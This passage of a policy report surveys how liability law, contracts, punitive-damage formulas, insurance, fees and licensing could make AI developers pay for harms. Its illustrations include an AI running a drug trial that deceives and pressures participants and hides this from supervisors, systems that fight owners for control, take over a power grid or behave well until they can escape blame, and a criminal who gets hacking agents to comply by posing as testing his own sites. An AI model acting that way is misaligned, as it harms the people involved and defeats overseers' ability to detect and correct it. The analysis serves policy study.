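| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if the model was defective | Overrides only conflicting laws | Introduced September 2025 |
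| Trump America AI Act | Yes, if the developer was negligent or the model defective | Overrides some laws but allows stronger ones | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, if safeguards were poor | No override reported | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Probably | No override reported | Draft, October 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | No | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
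| Senate negotiators' bill | Not yet clear | Overrides state AI laws | No public text by mid-September 2026 |
| AEGIS | No | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Private draft, October 2026 |

The Great American AI Act looks unlikely to pass soon. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers doubt it will get through committee. The bills that would help victims also face an obstacle, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules.

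### Bills that would protect developers from suits

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability in return for openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this the "carrot" approach, in which the law gives companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. A company that no longer fears lawsuits may be more willing to admit what went wrong. American law keeps accident investigators' reports out of damages trials for the same reason.

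The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would shield AI developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients, as long as the developers publish technical information about their models. The professionals would remain liable. A doctor can check an AI's advice better than a patient can, but if she has only two minutes to do it, the law would make her a "moral crumple zone", liable for errors she had little chance to catch.

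In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for very large disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act would affect the 100 firms, because their losses are too small for the Illinois bill and did not come from a professional's advice, as the RISE Act requires. Companies already have the least reason to consider disasters as large as those in the Illinois bill, because the damages could exceed everything they own, and the bill would protect them from liability for those same disasters.

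Milder versions protect companies that follow an approved set of practices. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm* describes state proposals that offer a "safe harbor" to firms using the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. This gives developers certainty, but only about the practices on the list. Under such a rule, a developer in the example that had documented its compliance might have owed nothing, even if it had ignored repeated signs that a customer was hacking.

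### How contracts shift the bill

While legislators debate who should pay for AI harm, AI companies' contracts already assign some of the cost to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make a business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms also capped each side's liability, with some exceptions, at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a customer that paid $120,000 a year and lost $5 million because of the model could recover at most 2.4% of its loss.

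Contracts like these do not bind the 100 firms, because a contract can limit the rights only of those who agreed to it, and the firms did not. The developer's terms with the criminal might require him to cover any claims from his misuse, but he can't be found, so the developer can't collect from him.

Such a promise, called an indemnity, matters more when the customer is an honest business. Suppose a bookkeeping company builds an agent on the model, the agent damages the accounts of outside firms, and a court orders the developer to pay those firms $2 million. Under an indemnity, the developer can demand that money from the bookkeeping company. If the company has only $300,000, the developer still bears $1.7 million. The indemnity doesn't change the victims' right to sue the developer, but any who also sue the bookkeeping company must compete with the developer for that company's $300,000.

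The terms therefore protect the developer best when the customer has enough money to honour them. They also shift the cost to companies that don't control the model. The bookkeeping company should answer for choosing to give the agent access to people's accounts, but it did not train the model and can't correct it. A developer that can pass the cost on has less reason to correct the model. Large customers may be able to negotiate, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

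A deployer can't use the same terms to avoid its own customers' claims. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour what its chatbot had told a passenger about refunds, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Under both the AI LEAD Act and the Trump America AI Act, terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The European directive already prevents companies from contracting out of the liability it creates. If some of the 100 firms subscribe to the same AI model for their own work, the developer could argue that the limit in their contracts covers this loss too. A court might well reject that, since the firms' own use of the model had nothing to do with the break-ins.

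### Hilbert's five layers

All these rules leave a court to work out whose decisions caused the harm. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, proposed a method for this in 2026. According to *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, he divides the life of an AI system into five layers of human choices. At each layer he asks who made the decision, whether it caused harm they could have foreseen, and how to divide the responsibility. He does not assume that everyone in the chain is at fault.

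| Layer | Choice in the example | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reward the model for completing difficult computing tasks | Developer |
| Training | How firmly to train it to refuse hacking | Developer |
| Deployment | Sell it to customers without checking who they are | Developer |
| Instructions | Order the agents to break in | Criminal |
| Care after release | How closely to watch for misuse | Developer |

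The objective seems blameless, because the same skill helps honest programmers. The training and deployment choices are harder to judge. The criminal carries more of the responsibility if the model refused obvious requests to hack and he got around this by pretending to test his own websites, and the developer carries more if the model complied right away.

Care after release is probably the firms' best argument. If each break-in took 23 hours, as in the real campaign, the agents spent 2,300 hours hacking on the developer's servers. Suppose that reasonable monitoring would have caught the criminal after the twentieth firm. The first 20 firms would have lost their money anyway, so poor monitoring did not cause their losses. It did contribute to the other 80, which lost

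80 × $50,000 = $4 million

The framework therefore gives a more precise answer than "the developer should pay" or "the criminal did it". It also shows that the firms need the developer's records as evidence of when it first had reason to be suspicious.

Hilbert does not claim that his method produces exact percentages of fault, and the method cannot create a duty to pay where the law imposes none. A court in a state that rejects claims for financial loss would dismiss the case even if the analysis clearly implicated the developer. The layers also cover only those involved with the AI, so they leave out the victims and their suppliers. If the criminal got in through a security hole that a firm had known about for a year, or one that a website builder had failed to fix, their inaction also contributed to the harm.

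Hilbert points to gaps in how the law could apply his method. For example, several companies may supply parts of the same system. The real hacker seems to have combined two developers' products, and ran them through Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, describes a harder case, in which one company's agent picks another company's agent partway through a task, so no person chose the combination. She wants the law to require records of each handover. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American toxic-waste law, under which one polluter may have to pay for a whole clean-up if nobody can divide the damage.

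Another gap is the lack of access to evidence. Hilbert would have courts presume that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless the company shows that it took adequate care. In the example, the developer would have to produce its monitoring records or risk losing the case, even if the firms did not know beforehand what the records contained.

He also worries that lawsuits take years while AI systems operate at enormous scale. Cost is another problem. If expert evidence about the model costs $1 million, no firm would spend that to recover $50,000. The 100 firms could share the cost, as the subpostmasters did when they sued the Post Office, but even if they won the full $5 million, the expert evidence alone would use up a fifth of it.

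## Proposals for AI disasters too large to compensate

A large AI developer could pay the 100 hacked firms their $5 million, but not the damages for a disaster that killed a million people. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, says American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Weil says insurance policies tend to pay out at most around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths.

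Suppose, purely as an illustration, that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

$10 trillion / 100,000 = $100 million

A developer worth $100 billion would be judgment-proof in such a disaster. Its expected loss is only $1 million, so it would turn down a $20 million safeguard that eliminated the risk. Larger damages would not change that decision, and if the disaster destroyed the courts, the developer would pay nothing.

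### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks earlier, when a similar failure causes a smaller harm that they can afford. Developers would be strictly liable for the smaller harm. Courts would add punitive damages for the disaster the developer had risked, even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless.

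Weil's main example is a company that has an AI system run a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 people ill, causing each $100,000 of harm, and they sue. Weil treats this as a near miss because a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have waited and deceived them for a more ambitious purpose. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he supposes that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

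Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One victim's punitive award is

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. Cₚ is the victim's own loss, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. Eₚ measures how much preventing the victim's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of such disasters. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, Eₚ is 1. If they reduce that risk by 10%, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

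Now suppose the model in the illustration has a 2% chance of causing a near miss that somebody successfully sues over. To make the developer expect to pay $100 million, the award must be

$100 million / 0.02 = $5 billion

and the $20 million safeguard becomes a bargain. The formula gives the same answer. If a single victim suffers all the harm in the near miss, the expected compensable harm is 2% of that victim's loss, so Cₚ / Cₜ is 50.

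Weil defines Cₜ as the harm expected beforehand, but later writes that courts need only estimate "how much legally compensable harm the system has actually done". On that reading, Cₚ / Cₜ is 1, the award is $100 million, and the developer expects to pay only $2 million. His clinical-trial example has the same flaw, because the awards add up to $2 billion only if the near miss happens. If the near miss had a 10% chance, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The proposal works only if courts use the harm expected beforehand.

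The last part of the formula assigns a larger share of the damages to the failures that matter most. For example, a model might fail in two ways, each with a 1% chance of a successful suit and each doing the same amount of harm. It could deceive its supervisors, for which Eₚ is 1, or miscalculate a dose, for which Eₚ is 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the award is about $8.3 billion for the deception and $1.7 billion for the miscalculation. The developer still expects to pay $100 million in total, but it gains five times as much from preventing the deception.

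Everything depends on the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and a tenfold error in that probability changes the award tenfold.

| Estimated chance of disaster | Expected harm | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $50 billion |

### What courts and juries could do with it

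American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil admits that victims could rarely prove either in an AI case. The size of the award is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. If the near miss did $10 million of harm, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. The Miami jury's $200 million punitive award against Tesla was less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

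Weil replies that punitive damages exist mainly because ordinary compensation sometimes deters too little, which can be true even when nobody was malicious. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and Weil concedes that courts did not follow them and are unlikely to follow him. He has more hope for legislatures, which can drop the malice requirement. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which he thinks might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. The Court could still object to the size of the award.

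Juries would have to estimate the risk from the testimony of opposing experts. Weil suggests that evaluators could help by listing ways a system might cause a disaster, then estimating the chance that the system is capable of each one and the chance that it would do it if capable. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a model could take over a power grid, and a 0.1% chance that it would try if it could, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the chances for the listed disasters gives a minimum estimate of the total risk, because nobody can list every possible disaster.

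He does not think juries need to be accurate, because they already put figures on pain and suffering, and developers will take the right amount of care if juries are not biased in one direction. But errors in estimating the probability do not cancel out, because an estimate ten times too high adds far more to the average award than one ten times too low subtracts. If juries were equally likely to choose each of the three probabilities in the table, their average award would be $18.5 billion, nearly four times the correct one. Judges could not easily correct this, since they overturn an award only if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

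Weil's better reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to guess before anything has happened. But a regulator can revise a mistaken rule the next year, whereas a developer may have to pay the $50 billion because of a jury's mistaken estimate.

### A fixed formula instead of an estimate

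The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a rule that leaves juries less to estimate. Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* takes its title from "foom", a nickname for an AI system that rapidly improves itself until nobody can control it. Hanson, who considers this less likely than many others do, wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and cost little if it is not. Developers would be strictly liable, would have to carry insurance, and would owe damages of

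D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N (which is not the N in Weil's formula) is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, was acting as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, had undergone a great change in its values, fought its owners for control, and stole property from outsiders.

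With M at $10 million and F at 4, a near miss that did $10 million of harm and met four of the conditions would cost

$20 million × 4⁴ = $5.12 billion

which is close to the award under Weil's formula. The jury never has to estimate the chance of a disaster. But a disagreement over one condition would change the award fourfold, to $1.28 billion or $20.48 billion. Weil objects that several of the conditions are matters of degree and that nothing justifies giving them equal weight. He also considers the formula arbitrary. Whoever chose F would have to consider how likely a disaster was, so the formula moves the guesswork from the jury to the legislature. That is still an improvement in one respect, because every developer would know the multiplier before deciding whether to release a model.

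### Disasters that give no warning

Under either formula, a developer pays only if a near miss happens and somebody sues. Weil admits in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his scheme would not work for disasters unlikely to give any warning. In the illustration, successful suits over near misses are 2,000 times as likely as the disaster, so an award of $5 billion accounts for a $10 trillion loss. If the suits were only 10 times as likely, the award would have to be $1 trillion.

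Filan worries about an AI system that behaves well until it can do great harm and get away with it. Weil answers that some dangerous systems will have narrow aims and will not be deterred by the prospect of being caught later, as in the drug trial, and that others will try to seize control and fail. For the scheme to work, developers only have to expect that at least one such failure is likely. The Hugging Face break-in was a near miss of this visible kind, but it is a poor guide to how a system that waits would behave. Weil acknowledges that he does not know how common near misses will be.

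A developer might also prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. Suppose a cheap filter cuts the chance of a near miss from 2% to 0.2% but leaves the chance of a disaster unchanged. With a fixed award of $5 billion, the developer's expected bill would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. As near misses become rarer, Cₜ falls and the award rises to $50 billion, so the expected bill stays the same. But the jury would have to work out how much rarer the filter had made near misses. And if the filter cut the chance to 0.02%, the award would rise to $500 billion, five times what the developer is worth. Since the developer couldn't pay more than it is worth, its expected bill would be only $20 million. Weil says he worries about this failure.

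Developers could also settle privately with the victims. Victims who kept the whole $5 billion would not accept much less, but Weil would send part of the money to an AI safety fund, and Hanson would spread most of it more widely. If the victims kept only 1%, or $50 million, they would be better off accepting $60 million to drop the case, and the developer would save $4.94 billion. A legislature that created such a fund would have to stop private settlements or let the state bring the claim itself.

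### Awards that no company could pay

Weil most wants to deter human extinction, but the award his formula requires for that risk could be more than a developer can pay. He often uses a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction as an example. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million each, the expected harm is $80 billion. With a 2% chance of a successful suit, the award would have to be $4 trillion. A developer worth $100 billion could lose only that much, so its expected loss would be $2 billion, or 2.5% of the expected harm. Because no one could sue after extinction, this threat would still have some effect, but it would not make the developer treat the risk as society should.

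### Compulsory insurance

Because developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more capable models. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require that much cover. A developer that could not afford a policy, or persuade its investors to put up the money instead, could not release the model. The rule would also restrain developers who do not believe in AI disasters, because they would have to convince an insurer that their systems were safe.

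On its own, insurance hardly changes the sum in the illustration. An insurer that provides $10 billion of cover expects to pay out only $100,000 for a disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and its premium would reflect that. A response to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover. Even at the top of that range, the expected payout is $1 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. Insurance has a much stronger effect when combined with near-miss awards. An insurer with a 2% chance of having to pay $5 billion would charge at least $100 million, which the developer would have to pay before anything went wrong. However, some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule as well.

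Insurers offer far less cover than this. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would pay 1% of the award in the illustration. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover for their AI liabilities, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic told prospective shareholders in 2026 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

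Businesses that merely use AI often do not know whether their insurance covers the losses it causes. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude such losses. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. In 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

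| Exclusion | What it removes from a business's liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal or advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage caused by the company's products or completed work |

National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes these forms and predicts that insurers will add exclusions to other policies, including those that protect directors. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, so the count does not show how many businesses have lost cover. Specialist AI policies cover some of the excluded risks, but some apply only to a named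 model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced AI.

People in the industry disagree about whether this caution is useful. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions are a "backward step" that will cause more disputes. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that insurance should speed up the adoption of AI. Weil wants it to act as a brake. While insurers offer only $50 million, a law requiring $10 billion of cover would effectively ban any model whose developer could not raise the money itself. Weil would accept that result, since the developer would have failed to convince anybody with money at stake that its model was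 safe. But an insurer may refuse because it has no data on a new risk, even if the risk is small. The law professor Mark Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

The rest of the industry might be a cheaper source of extra money. Under a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the leading AI companies would together cover damages that one of them could not pay. Riskier companies would owe more, so each would have a reason to become safer and to watch the others, as American reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. The proposal suggests estimating risk partly from a company's computing power and AI revenue. Those figures measure a company's size better than how careful it is, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one.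 If the leading companies were worth $3 trillion in total, they could also pay less than a third of the damage in the illustration.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Some industry officials want the American government to cover AI risks that insurers won't. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, proposes making developers pay for that protection. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to buy cover from the state and pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk.

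In the illustration, the fee would be $100 million. The developer would pay it whether or not a near miss ever happened, so the scheme would still work for a disaster that came without warning. A tenfold error would change the fee to $10 million or $1 billion. Weil's awards could be wrong by the same proportion, but a developer is much more likely to survive a mistaken bill for $1 billion than one for $50 billion.

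The state would put a value on each type of disaster and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it is. Trout would reward honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the respondents predict on average that 10% of them will put the risk at 1 in 10,000, but 25% actually do. The people who gave that answer earn a bonus, because its unexpected popularity suggests that they know something. If most others are answering honestly, each person should expect to earn the most by answering honestly too. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would also fine developers for colluding and reward whistleblowers who report it.

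The fees could pay for safety research. Trout proposes that the state add more money to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the state would raise the total to $16 million, but if one developer gave $4 million alone, the state would add nothing. A project useful to the whole industry would therefore attract the most public money.

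Trout thinks a developer facing Weil's punitive damages might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. A yearly survey would show developers more clearly which risks they had to reduce. But the fee he proposes might not reward care either. He criticises the fees that the American government once charged nuclear plants because they depended only on each plant's maximum power. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute (the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for efficiency). If the fee depended on that alone, a developer could lower it only by training a smaller model. To reward better safeguards, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions.

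Trout admits that the state could not compensate anyone after human extinction. For that risk, the fee would be a tax, even if the law called it insurance. His companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also proposes limiting developers' liability for events that cause or could easily have caused a catastrophe, and requiring them to insure against that liability, as nuclear operators do. Weil rejects the nuclear model because he thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent the disaster.

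### A tax on risk

A legislature could charge the $100 million directly, without promising to insure anything. Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax but doubts that a tax would work as well for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can tax tonnes. But AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Weil also says that if regulators could measure each model's risk well enough to tax it, they could simply decide whether to allow it. That does not quite follow, as he partly concedes, because they might not know how much good the model would do. A tax lets the developer, who has a better idea of the model's value, decide whether it is worth the charge.

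| Proposal | What the developer pays in the illustration | Does a near miss have to happen? | If the estimated risk is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | $5 billion | Yes | $50 billion |
| Hanson's formula | $5.12 billion | Yes | No change, once legislators have set F |
| $10 billion of compulsory insurance, without near-miss awards | At least $100,000 for the disaster risk | No | At least $1 million |
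| State insurance with a risk-based fee | $100 million | No | $1 billion |
| Tax on risk | $100 million | No | $1 billion |

### Licensing and prohibition

All these proposals let a developer take the risk if it is willing to pay. If a disaster could leave nobody able to pay or receive compensation, a government might instead refuse permission in advance. Weil himself suggests that, if near misses turn out to be rare, AI could come under a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a drug.

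Licensing also requires less accurate estimates than damages do. Suppose the model in the illustration would bring society $10 billion of benefits. It should go ahead whether the expected harm is $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, so a licensing body that estimated $100 million could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and still make the right decision. But once the developer had its licence, it would gain nothing from reducing the expected harm from $1 billion to $10 million, whereas a fee or the threat of damages would give it a reason to do so.

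Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI directly. They argue that courts adapt too slowly and cannot deal with the largest harms, and that liability will not deter some developers because they misjudge the danger. Weil replies that legislators could announce the liability rules in advance and that compulsory insurance would restrain reckless developers. He also thinks regulators know too little to write good rules. Regulators can require precautions that already exist, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, and a developer that had to pay for its risks would have a reason to find out. Rules can also become outdated before they take effect. One example, from Lawfare, is a safety audit required only for models above a fixed size, which would miss smaller models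 that had become as dangerous.

These are good arguments against relying on detailed safety rules, but they are weaker against a prohibition. A government that does not know how to make a system safe can still forbid it until somebody does. Weil objects to a ban on political grounds. He doubts Congress would pass one and thinks enforcing it worldwide would be extremely difficult. Strong liability faces a milder version of the same problem, since developers could move to countries with weaker laws. Weil would like treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments, though he accepts that the United States and China may never agree to one.

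Liability has other gaps that make it doubtful as the main tool for preventing AI disasters. It would do little if a state took over the leading laboratories, because governments can usually shield themselves from lawsuits and their officials care more about votes than damages. It also misses indirect harm. For example, a company might publish research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading developer might then rush out an unsafe model. Nobody could plausibly sue the company that published the research for what that model did.

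Licensing and liability can also work together. Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much insurance a model needs before its release, instead of only allowing or forbidding the release. This would make sense for disasters that insurers could largely pay for, while refusal would still make sense for the rest. He also proposes that any licensing law state that a licence does not protect the developer from lawsuits, because judges sometimes treat safety regulations as a replacement for lawsuits.
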